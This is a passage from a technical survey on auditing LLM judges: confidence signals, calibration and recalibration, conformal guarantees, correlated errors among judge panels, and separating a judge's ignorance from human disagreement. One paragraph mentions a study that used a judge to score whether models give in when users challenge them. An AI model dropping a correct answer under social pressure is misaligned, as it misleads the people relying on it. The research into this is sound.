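|---|---|---|---|
| 88% / 88% | 0 | 0.106 | 0.50 |
| 99% / 90% | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.77 |
| 95% / 60% | 0 | 0.086 | 0.77 |

The two judges have nearly the same Brier score. The first is perfectly calibrated, but a person who reviews 200 of its verdicts will find only about 24 of the 120 errors. The second is overconfident throughout, but the same person would find 80 errors by reviewing its 200 less confident verdicts.

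An auditor who uses confidence to choose which judgments humans label therefore needs it to rank those judgments well by how likely they are to be wrong. Calibration matters when the auditor uses the confidence value itself, for instance to accept every judgment above 90% or to set label quotas by Neyman's rule. Overconfident probabilities distort those quotas.

### How to obtain confidence, and what it costs

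| Signal | How the auditor obtains it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | Reads the probability the model gave to "pass" or "A" | No extra call, but the provider has to expose probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Asks the judge for a percentage | A few extra words of output |
| Repeated runs | Runs the same prompt several times and counts how often the verdict stays the same | One call per run |
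| Reworded or reordered prompts | Rewords the criteria or swaps the two answers | One call per version |
| Several judges | Counts how many models give the same verdict | The sum of their prices |
| Simulated annotators | Runs the judge several times, each time with labelled examples from a different person | One longer call per simulated person, plus the labelled examples |
| Probe on internal activations | Trains a small classifier to predict errors from the model's internal state | Labelled verdicts for training and access to the model's internals |

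The last signal is unavailable for most closed commercial models. Researchers have tried several forms of it on open models. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) mentions one, by Lai and colleagues, that calibrates a judge from activity across its layers.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced simulated annotators and compared them with two cheaper signals. The judge sees five labelled examples from one annotator, then five from another, and so on for five annotators, and its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer. The results for GPT-4-turbo were:

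| Signal | Chatbot answers: ECE | Chatbot answers: AUROC | Summaries: ECE | Summaries: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five sets of examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

The third row is a control that replaced the human labels with coin flips. On chatbot answers, the control produced most of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from varying the prompt, which requires no human labels. On summaries, the control improved calibration but hardly changed the ranking.

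Stated confidence did worst at ranking in that comparison, and the usual advice was to prefer token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested up to 18 models on three datasets and found that stated confidence is now a better signal than token probabilities for leading proprietary models released after 2025. Stated confidence improved further when the prompt warned against overconfidence and had the judge debate itself. This prompt reduced the newer models' accuracy only slightly but made older models measurably worse.

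How well a judge's confidence predicts its errors depends heavily on the task. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, asked judges for a probability with each verdict. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.89 on ordinary preference pairs (the RewardBench benchmark), 0.91 on difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively wrong (JudgeBench), and 0.83 on whether supplied evidence supports an answer. But when three other judges had to spot made-up claims in chatbot responses without reference text, they agreed with the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 91% to 96%. The paper gives an AUROC on this task for only one of the three, which scored 0.498.

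A judge can also score well but have poorly calibrated confidence. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had eight models score texts on 14 qualities such as politeness, and counted a score as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human score. GPT-5-mini's scores had the highest rank correlation with human scores, 0.61, but its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.47. Confidence estimated from repeated runs was worse calibrated than stated confidence in seven of the eight models.

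Wang and colleagues also show that filtering labels by a model's confidence can make an analysis less accurate. They had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from US Federal Reserve minutes for how strongly they favoured tight monetary policy, then used a regression to relate the ratings to inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's. Keeping only the sentences the model rated with more than 90% confidence should have removed errors, but it reduced the slope to 0.026.

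### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

Repeating a prompt measures how random the judge is, but a judge can make the same error every time. For example, a judge whose instructions omit the 30-day refund rule may well approve a promise of a refund after 40 days in ten runs out of ten. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the judge JEV changed no verdicts in 96 repeated requests, although it gets 21% of JudgeBench pairs wrong. Rewording the criteria changed more verdicts, 4 out of 48.

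In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments and found high consistency across repeated runs alongside severe position bias. A judge can show both, because one that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every run. Soumik, as described earlier, found almost no position bias in five judges, so the bias varies by model. On JudgeBench, GPT-4.1 mini picked whichever answer came first on 83 of 350 pairs, while GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of pairs when the answers were swapped.

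Swapping the answers requires one extra call, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the judge. JEV reversed 95 of 1,850 verdicts after the swap, but its original confidence was below 90% in 92 of those cases. Averaging its probabilities from the two orders left its AUROC almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro originally had at least 90% confidence in over half of the verdicts it reversed, and averaging raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91.

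For judges that give different scores on each run, an auditor may want the average score and has to decide where to spend the runs. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, give the next run to the item with the largest value of

variance of the judge's scores / number of runs so far

Saha and colleagues allocate runs in proportion to the variance of each item's scores, which limits the largest error on any single item. If one item's scores have a variance of 1 and another's 0.25, a budget of 50 runs divides into 40 and 10. Neyman's rule, which minimises the error of an overall average, uses standard deviations and would divide them 33 to 17. With B runs in total, the largest error under Saha and colleagues' method is about √(sum of the variances / B), ignoring a logarithmic factor. The variances aren't known in advance, so a second version of the method estimates them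 from a few initial runs on every item. This version needed about half as many runs as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error. However, it estimates the judge's own average score, which can be wrong even when the estimate is precise.

### Judges that share errors

Even if eight of ten different models judge a passage relevant, their agreement may not be strong evidence that it is. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* explains that judges with similar training, the same prompt or a common blind spot can all make the same mistake.

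*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures the problem on 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula for correlated votes gives the number of independent judges the panel is worth:

number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items and all nine were right on 290. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. When this panel is unanimous, it could therefore be wrong up to 15% of the time, and an auditor who checks only items where the judges disagree will miss those errors. Of the wrong answers on the 51 items, 51% came from the same mistake of reporting a contradiction that wasn't there.

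It is unclear whether better vote counting can repair this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, by Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan at Amazon, uses only the judges' verdicts to estimate how reliable each judge is and how strongly each pair is correlated, then discounts redundant votes. With ten judges, this raised accuracy over a reliability-weighted vote from 82.0% to 91.2% on relevance, from 69.4% to 79.2% on toxicity and from 73.7% to 80.6% on summaries. The paper warns that ignoring these correlations can produce confident wrong answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports much smaller gains from aggregation. Established methods closed at most 11% of the gap its panel left, even with access to the correct answers. Both results may be right, since the tasks and methods differ, but no sensible way of counting votes can correct an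 item on which every judge makes the same mistake.

Disagreement among judges can still help an auditor, especially when the judges are lenient. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Majority voting barely helped, because most of the panel passed almost everything. AICET proposed letting a minority of judges veto an output instead. By the same logic, an auditor with a lenient panel might have a person check every item that at least one judge marked "fail".

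### Recalibration and its label needs

Recalibration replaces each confidence with a corrected value, using a function fitted to human-labelled verdicts. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, fits one number, T. It converts a confidence s into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divides by T and converts back. With T = 2, 99% becomes 91% and 90% becomes 75%. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope and a shift. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It can follow any rising curve, but it needs more labels and assigns the same value to all verdicts on a step.

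Quantile matching corrects a judge's scores rather than its confidence. It replaces each score with the human score at the same percentile. If the judge gives 60% of replies a 4 or lower and people give 60% a 3 or lower, the judge's 4 becomes a 3. Subasic and colleagues compared 17 recalibration methods on four judges and five datasets, and quantile matching ranked first overall. But it doesn't take into account which human score belongs to which reply, so it would reproduce the human distribution even if the judge scored at random.

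Recalibration does little to help an auditor choose which verdicts to check. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged. Subasic and colleagues found the same in practice for scores, with a median rank correlation between judge and human of 0.494 before and after recalibration.

Wang and colleagues fitted calibration maps to 1,000 labels for each quality they measured. Platt scaling reduced ECE from as much as 0.70 to 0.04 or less by pulling all the confidences towards the average accuracy. The researchers call this "resolution collapse" and prefer temperature scaling. But Platt scaling gave DeepSeek-R1-7B's token probabilities a better Brier score (0.170) than temperature scaling did (0.220). It also preserves the ranking of the verdicts as long as the fitted slope is positive. The confidences probably moved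 so close together because they contained little information to begin with.

Even temperature scaling, which fits only one number, can make a judge's probabilities worse when there are few labels. Li, Miao and colleagues fitted JEV's temperatures on small pilot sets, including 64 RewardBench pairs and 32 JudgeBench pairs. On held-out items, the probabilities improved for evidence checking but got worse for RewardBench and JudgeBench. The fitted temperatures ranged from 0.65, which makes confidence more extreme, to 4.45, which makes it much less extreme, so no single temperature would have suited all three tasks.

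### Moving a calibration map to another domain

An auditor with labels for one task might hope to reuse them on the next. Afrin and Shihab tested this in 1,176 transfers between eight domains, including arithmetic, code, reading comprehension and summaries. They fitted each map on 24 labelled items from one domain and counted it as harmful if it worsened the Brier score in another. For comparison, they fitted maps to just 16 labels from the new domain. In the main set of 448 transfers, which used eight small judges, the results were:

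| Recalibration method | Average change in Brier score (negative is better) | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, fitted on one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, fitted on one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, fitted on one other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, fitted on all other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

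Calibration maps fitted to 16 local labels beat every map borrowed from another domain, and did so again when a different model had written the answers. But these judges started with an average Brier score of 0.414, where lower is better, and the best method reduced it to 0.243. That is barely below the 0.25 that constant 50% confidence would score, so the method mostly removed gross overconfidence. Borrowed maps can help better judges less and harm them more. With four newer judges, Platt maps from another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt maps fitted to 16 local labels lowered it by 0.052.

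Comparing the judge's accuracy in the two domains does not reliably show whether a map will transfer. Afrin and Shihab's proof uses a judge that gives 25% confidence to half of the answers and 75% to the rest. In the first domain, both figures match the share of answers that are correct. In the second, the answers given 25% confidence are correct 75% of the time, and those given 75% are correct 25% of the time. Half of the answers are correct in both domains, but the judge's calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5.

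Recalibrating a judge's confidence can also make a threshold that used to work perform worse. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling but kept the threshold for accepting answers at 50% confidence, the share accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the average cost of decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The auditor therefore has to reset the threshold after any recalibration.

### Guarantees for accepted verdicts

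*Trust or Escalate* avoids the need for calibrated confidence by choosing a threshold directly from human labels. The procedure is:

1. The auditor sets the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, say 10%, and the acceptable risk of missing that target, say another 10%.
2. People label a calibration set, a random sample of the judge's workload. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 items.
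3. The auditor starts with a very strict confidence threshold and counts the disagreements among the verdicts above it.
4. From that count, the auditor computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, using the binomial distribution.
5. If the bound is within the target, the auditor tries a slightly lower threshold, and stops at the first failure. The last threshold that passed is the one to use.
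6. In use, the judge's verdict stands if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the judge abstains and the item goes to a stronger judge or a person.

Suppose 200 of the 500 verdicts have at least 95% confidence and people disagree with 12 of them. The observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is 8.8%, so this threshold passes. At 90% confidence there are 300 verdicts with 24 disagreements. This threshold fails because the upper bound is 10.4%, even though the observed rate of 8% looks acceptable. The auditor therefore stays at 95% and accepts about 40% of verdicts. Even with no disagreements, a threshold would need at least 22 labelled verdicts above it to pass.

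The caution in step 4 makes the method much more likely to meet its target. For summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the full method used three judges of increasing strength. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and accepted 55.7% of verdicts. GPT-4-turbo alone, with a threshold based on the observed rate, met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the full method met the target in 91.0% of splits and accepted 63.2% of verdicts. Accepting every verdict for which GPT-4-turbo's confidence was above 85% met the target in 0.1% of splits. Simulated annotators mattered less than the bound. Using five instead of one more than quadrupled the cost and raised the share of accepted chatbot verdicts by 2.3 points.

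The guarantee covers the average of the accepted verdicts, so the judge can do much worse on one type of reply than on the rest. It also assumes that new items resemble the calibration items. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and evaluating answers from others, and the accepted verdicts still met the target more than 90% of the time.

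The items on which the judge abstained were also harder for people. When three to five people labelled each item, an average of 82% chose the majority answer on the abstained items, compared with 90% on the accepted ones. One person's label therefore won't always settle an abstained item.

The procedure works best when disagreement falls steadily as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for GPT-4 disagreement sometimes doesn't fall steadily, and argues that this undermines the guarantee. In theory, testing a list of thresholds fixed in advance controls the risk even then, but a few mistakes among the most confident verdicts can stop the search early and leave the auditor with few accepted verdicts or none. Jin and colleagues train a small network on the probabilities the judge gives when shown different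 sets of examples. The network learns to rank verdicts people agreed with above verdicts they rejected, by a margin that is also adjusted during training. They report that this ranks verdicts better and meets the target more often.

*SCOPE* (2026) applies a similar idea to pairwise comparisons. It averages the probability the judge gives an answer over both orders, then computes the entropy of the result. If the judge gives an answer a 90% probability when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60% and the entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 at 50%. The method then finds the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts within a chosen limit. Entropy ranks pairs exactly as the averaged confidence would, so the benefit comes from judging each pair in both orders.

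For scores, conformal prediction gives a range that should contain the human score with a chosen probability. In the simplest version, the auditor measures the gap between the judge's score and the human score on each calibration item. With 99 items and a target of 90%, the range extends above and below the judge's score by the 90th smallest gap. If that gap is 1 point, a judge score of 4 becomes a range of 3 to 5, and such ranges contain the human score 90% to 91% of the time on average. The method requires no assumptions about the judge, but again new items have to resemble the calibration items. Every range has the same width, so the ranges don't show the auditor which items to check.

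More elaborate versions vary the width of the range from item to item. In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) compared nine of them on summaries and reasoning tasks. The two that reached 90% coverage most consistently also produced the widest ranges. Some with narrower ranges often had coverage below 85%, so an auditor should check coverage on held-out items. Liu also combines ranges from several judges, then uses another set of labels to widen the combined range.

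### A confidence threshold tested on new workloads

The most complete recent test of confidence as a filter used JEV, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and no text. JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and takes 0.15 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra costs $12.18 and takes 1.89 seconds. Li, Miao and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence, averaged over both orders of each pair, reached a threshold, and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. They set the threshold at 90% using 96 labelled pairs, then tested it on the first two sets below. The third set was a live test on two new workloads, for which they chose separate thresholds of 95% and 99% using 100 labelled pairs from each.

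| Test pairs | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | Share escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| New workloads (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The signal in the first two rows could also help a person find JEV's errors. Across those 1,610 pairs, the escalated 31.5% contained 85% of the errors. A reviewer would find an error in about one escalated pair in four, compared with one in eleven in a random sample. JEV was wrong on about 2% of the pairs it kept.

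These results depend on a good threshold, and a threshold chosen using only 96 labels can be a bad one. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the same rule set the threshold at 70%, and accuracy on JudgeBench fell 4.8 points below that of GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench. In simulations with GPT-6 Astra, thresholds chosen from the observed loss of accuracy lowered accuracy by more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points reduced this share to about 5% with 96 labels, and using a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to 0.6%.

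JEV's confidence predicted errors least well where something misled the judge. Its AUROC was 0.84 when the two answers matched in style, 0.76 when the worse answer was written more elaborately, and 0.57 on pairs that tested explicit formatting instructions.

A second judge would have caught few of JEV's most confident errors. JEV reported 100% confidence on 2,332 items and disagreed with the benchmark's label on about 2% of them. JEV and GPT-6 Astra were either both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. When a person rechecked 26 evidence-checking answers that the benchmark counted as wrong for both judges, the evidence did not support the benchmark's label in 24 of them.

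## Experiments that separate a judge's ignorance from human disagreement

Before requesting a human label for a doubtful verdict, an auditor would like to know why it is doubtful. In the earlier example, the judge might be equally unsure about the curt reply and the refund reply, even though people disagree only about the curt one. Its probabilities wouldn't show this difference. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that any set of predicted probabilities is compatible with two situations. The correct answers may be spread in exactly those proportions, in which case the model's probabilities are already right, or they may be spread very differently. Any score computed from the probabilities alone is the same in both situations.

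Tomov and colleagues tested how much this matters on question answering, using open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. One of their signals measures how far three models' predictions differ. On trivia questions with a single right answer, it ranked questions well by the models' true error, with a concordance of 0.85 to 0.87 (as with AUROC, 0.5 is chance). On questions with several correct answers, the same signal scored 0.50 to 0.60. Probes on the models' internal activations did little better, at 0.56 to 0.65. They estimated the true spread of answers from how often each one appears in Wikipedia, so it is only approximate, but the drop is large.

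A second human label on each item helps separate a judge's ignorance from human disagreement. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with X-rays in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Suppose a model gives each scan in a large group a 50% chance of needing a cast. Doctors might be evenly split on every scan, or they might all agree that half the scans need a cast and half don't, while the model can't tell which are which. With one label per scan, half the labels will be yes in either case. With two independent labels per scan, the doctors will differ on half the scans in the first case and on none in the second. Pairs of labels therefore show how much people disagree on average across items with the same prediction, though they reveal little about any single item.

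### Trust counted in labels

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, builds a small statistical model for LLM judges on the same distinction. For each item, some share of the pool of qualified people would choose each label. Nobody observes these shares directly, so the model represents the auditor's belief about them as a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter per label. The proportions between the parameters give the auditor's best guess of the shares, and their total measures the evidence behind that guess. Parameters of (5, 4.5, 0.5) and (50, 45, 5) give the same best guess, but the second set represents much more certainty.

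Before anyone labels the item, the belief is centred on the judge's predicted distribution, and its total is the trust the judge has earned, counted in labels. A trust of 5 means that the judge's prediction counts for as much as five human labels. Real labels are then simply added:

parameters = trust × judge's prediction + number of human labels of each kind

Suppose staff can rate a reply as pass, borderline or fail. The judge predicts that 60% of them would pass it, 30% would call it borderline and 10% would fail it. With a trust of 5, the parameters start at (3, 1.5, 0.5). Five people then label the reply. Two pass it and three call it borderline. The parameters become (5, 4.5, 0.5), which total 10, so the best guess is now 50% pass, 45% borderline and 5% fail.

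The usual measure of how uncertain the next label is would be the entropy of that best guess, which is highest when the shares are equal. Lail splits it in two:

entropy of the best guess = expected human disagreement + mutual information

Expected human disagreement is the average entropy of the sets of shares the auditor still considers possible, weighted by plausibility. Mutual information is how much the auditor can expect to learn about the true shares from one more label. Active-learning researchers have used it since 2011, under the name BALD, to choose which items to label. The table applies the split to the reply above (A) and two others that nobody has labelled.

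| Reply | Trust + labels | Best guess | Entropy | Expected disagreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 5 | 50 / 45 / 5% | 0.856 | 0.772 | 0.084 |
| B | 5 + 0 | 50 / 45 / 5% | 0.856 | 0.708 | 0.147 |
| C | 5 + 0 | 80 / 15 / 5% | 0.613 | 0.475 | 0.137 |

Entropy can't distinguish A from B because it depends only on the best guess, and the two guesses are identical. Mutual information is nearly twice as high for B, where less evidence supports the guess. It also ranks C above A, while entropy does the opposite. Lail gives a simpler score too, for an auditor who wants to reduce squared error:

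value of one more label = (1 − sum of the squared shares in the best guess) / (total evidence + 1)²

By this measure, a label on B is worth 3.4 times as much as one on A.

Both scores can miss the judge's confident mistakes, because entropy is low when the judge is confident and mutual information can never exceed the entropy it is part of. If the judge predicts that 99% of staff would pass a reply and 1% would fail it, the entropy is 0.056, so the reply would rank below A in the queue however little we trusted the judge. If that prediction were a mistake about the refund rule, the reply would stay there until someone labelled it for another reason, such as a random check.

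### Learning how far to trust the judge

Lail estimates trust by regression. The logarithm of the trust depends on four kinds of feature: how much the judge's prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, the judge's stated confidence, the number of labels the item already has, and how closely the item's text resembles that of labelled items. The regression estimates how closely people's labels tend to follow the judge's prediction, but does not correct the prediction itself.

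Items with a single label contribute nothing to this estimate. Under the model, the chance that one label is "pass" equals the judge's predicted share, whatever the trust. With two labels, the trust starts to matter. If the judge predicts an even split between pass and fail, the chance that two people give the same label is

(trust / 2 + 1) / (trust + 1)

This is 58% at a trust of 5. As trust grows, it approaches 50%, because people are evenly split on each reply. As trust falls to zero, it approaches 100%, because people agree on each reply but the judge can't predict their verdict. Lail considers a few hundred labelled items enough to fit the regression, but only items with at least two labels count.

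Many audits have few such items. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which used an LLM judge to decide whether models give in when challenged, is more careful than most. It compared the judge with human labels on 152 items and collected a second person's labels on 30 of them. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.395 on whether the model had held firm or given in, and the judge agreed with them at 0.405 to 0.469 on the same items. The study concludes that most of the disagreement came from ambiguous items rather than a systematic fault in the judge. Thirty pairs of labels are weak evidence for that conclusion, and far too few to estimate how trust varies with several features.

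### Simulated pools and loaded dice

Lail first ran simulations, the main one of which generated 2,000 items from the model, revealed up to ten labels on each, and then added more labels to a tenth of them. When items differed only in how many labels they already had, choosing them by entropy lost 35% of the error reduction that the best possible choice would have achieved. When trust also varied widely, it lost 81%, barely better than the 85% lost by choosing at random. Ranking by the estimated value of a label stayed close to the best possible. When every item had the same trust and the same number of labels, the two rankings reduced error by exactly the same amount.

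These figures are favourable partly because the simulation satisfied the method's assumptions. A harsher simulation violated them by letting the quality of the judge's predictions vary and corrupting its stated confidence. With features from the judge alone, the method still beat entropy by about 50 percentage points when the confidence was badly miscalibrated, and even when it was inverted, because the regression learned the reversed relationship. When the confidence carried no information, the advantage fell to 3.6 points. Adding a mediocre measure of familiarity that didn't come from the judge raised the advantage to 23.5 points.

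The next experiment used a real judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 simulated three-sided dice whose biases Lail knew exactly. The judge read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would divide among the three faces. Some descriptions contained no information about the bias, while others gave a weak hint, a direction, or strong information. Up to ten actual rolls served as the "human labels", and the entropy of a die's true bias stood in for human disagreement. The error was the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares (the Manhattan distance), which can be at most 2. For example, an estimate of 60%, 30% and 10% when the truth is 50%, 45% and 5% has an error of 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30.

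The split separated ignorance from disagreement. Estimated disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with error. Mutual information had a correlation of 0.66 with error and 0.08 with true disagreement. With more rolls, mutual information fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true average of 0.892.

Stated confidence was useless for finding the judge's errors:

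| Description of the die | Judge's average error | Stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 (Lail gives both) | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge predicted equal shares when it had no information, and its confidence may have reflected that this was the best answer available. That wouldn't explain its low confidence in almost perfect predictions. Sending the least confident predictions for labelling did no better than choosing predictions at random.

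The dice experiment is weaker evidence that the method chooses better labels. Undivided entropy already had a correlation of 0.57 with the error, not far below 0.66, because this judge's predictions were most spread out when it had the least information. Lail also gave the regression the kind of description each die had, which was the main cause of the judge's ignorance. An auditor of the refund chatbot would not have the equivalent data, since the statistical model is needed precisely to find which replies depend on a rule missing from the prompt.

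It isn't clear that the formula is better than showing the judge the labels. When Lail showed the judge the labels, its revised predictions had an average error of 0.258. Using the formula to combine the same labels with the judge's original predictions gave an average error of 0.262 with the description types and 0.307 without them. On these figures, the formula at best matches showing the judge the labels, though Lail counts the result as a win for the formula.

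### What exact answers are good for

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a more varied set of questions with known answers. It uses rules to simulate three worlds: peer review, company defaults, and AI agents that may be leaking a secret. A model reads a memo that leaves out some of the relevant facts, and the correct probability of each outcome follows exactly from the rules. For example, the paper described in one memo has an 86.0% chance of acceptance. With 25 labelled memos in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra gave the most accurate probabilities of 16 models on peer review, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in the other two worlds. A judge's success at predicting dice is therefore weak evidence of how well it would predict anything else.

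Adding labels to the prompt can also increase error. On peer review, going from no labelled memos to 50 reduced JEV's error from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. Error here is KL divergence, which is zero for perfect probabilities.

Known answers are most useful for testing the measures themselves, since real data can't show whether a measure is wrong. When Dai and colleagues ran a standard test of calibration within subgroups on the exactly correct probabilities, it reported some error at every sample size they tried. They also found that a predictor can match the observed splits among a few labels per item and still be far from the true probabilities. With two labels per item, the observed positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so items that all have a true rate of 50% look far more varied than they are.

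Such experiments can't establish how often real judges are ignorant in the way the designer chose, or how much an auditor would gain. Dai and colleagues generated their memos from fixed templates, with a known rule behind each outcome. Unlike a die, human raters read a criterion inconsistently and make some of the same mistakes as the judge.

### A replay on human labels

To test real disagreement, Lail used ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail used half of the labels on each pair to fit the model and simulate buying labels, and the other half to measure the error. The same judge predicted how the 100 people would split among the three answers. Its average error was 0.458, about three times the 0.158 difference between the two halves of the labels, yet its stated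 confidence averaged 90.3.

Each pair started with between zero and ten labels. Each rule then chose a tenth of the pairs, 311, for further labelling:

| Pairs labelled | Total error removed | Gain over entropy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mutual information | 15.0 | 6.8 (1.7 to 11.9) |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 | 6.1 (0.0 to 12.4) |
| Highest value of one more label | 12.7 | 4.5 (−2.2 to 9.4) |
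| Random | 8.3 | 0.1 (−5.5 to 5.6) |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 | – |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 | −0.1 (−5.8 to 5.1) |

Mutual information removed 83% more error than entropy for the same number of labels, but entropy did no better than chance. The average gain was also small, at 0.048 per chosen pair against 0.026 with entropy. The advantage of mutual information grew to 12.8 when a fifth of the pairs were chosen, and was inconclusive for budgets below a tenth. Lail had planned the comparison using the value of one more label as the main result, but it was inconclusive. Because seven rules were compared, the best one will look somewhat better than it is. The intervals cover only the random variation in which labels were drawn, so they don't show how the rules would compare on other sentences.

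The second row shows the more serious problem. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as mutual information (the difference was 0.7, with an interval from −6.3 to 7.1), and it requires no regression and no judge. This happened because the fitted trust was about five labels for every pair, typically varying by only about 25%, so total evidence was roughly five plus the number of existing labels. When two pairs have the same best guess, a new label is worth about seven times as much on a pair with no labels as on one with ten, so mutual information mostly chose pairs by how few labels they had.

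In most audits, a few items have one label each and the rest have none. If trust is uniform, all the unlabelled items have the same evidence, and mutual information ranks them almost exactly as entropy does. On ChaosNLI, the entropy of the judge's prediction correlated only weakly with its error (0.11). Choosing the items with the fewest labels doesn't help either, because thousands of items have none, and choosing among them is just random sampling.

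The method could still do better where a judge is much more familiar with some items than others. For example, a support chatbot's judge might be familiar with delivery questions but not with refunds. Lail knows of no public dataset that has both this variation and many labels per item, and recommends that anyone who runs such a test commit in advance to comparing the method with the counting rule. Each experiment so far has used one judge model and one prompt design.

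*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested image classifiers, using disagreement among human annotators as the ground truth, and found that the two halves of the standard entropy split underperformed in practice. One alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image lies from the classifier's training data. It tracked the classifier's ignorance and was uncorrelated with human disagreement, so it pairs well with a separate estimate of disagreement. Lail's similarity to labelled items is the same kind of signal, but ChaosNLI offered little information for it to use.

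### When one person would accept two ratings

Lail's model counts any split among labels as disagreement between people. But sometimes a person would accept more than one rating, and the form allows only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examines how this affects an audit. Suppose 100 people decide whether a comment is toxic. Twenty think only "yes" is reasonable, 50 think only "no" is, and 30 would accept either. If those 30 choose at random, the expected result is 35 yes and 65 no. A pool of 35 people who firmly say yes and 65 who firmly say no would produce the same result.

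The difference matters to a moderator who removes any comment that at least half of readers could reasonably call toxic. The moderator would remove the comment based on the mixed pool, where 50 people would accept "toxic", but keep it based on the firm pool, where only 35 would. The paper proves that an auditor can't tell the two pools apart from forced-choice labels, however many are collected, unless the form has an option for every combination of acceptable ratings. Here that means adding "maybe" and telling people to use it when both answers are reasonable. The auditor can instead ask people to mark every rating they would accept. The paper calls the ratings a person marks a response set.

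Forced choices can also make a good judge look bad. If people tend to answer "no" when torn and the judge tends to answer "yes", the auditor will record a disagreement even when both would have accepted either answer. In the final version of the paper, which reports experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels could lead to one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets. On toxicity, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets and second to last by forced choice.

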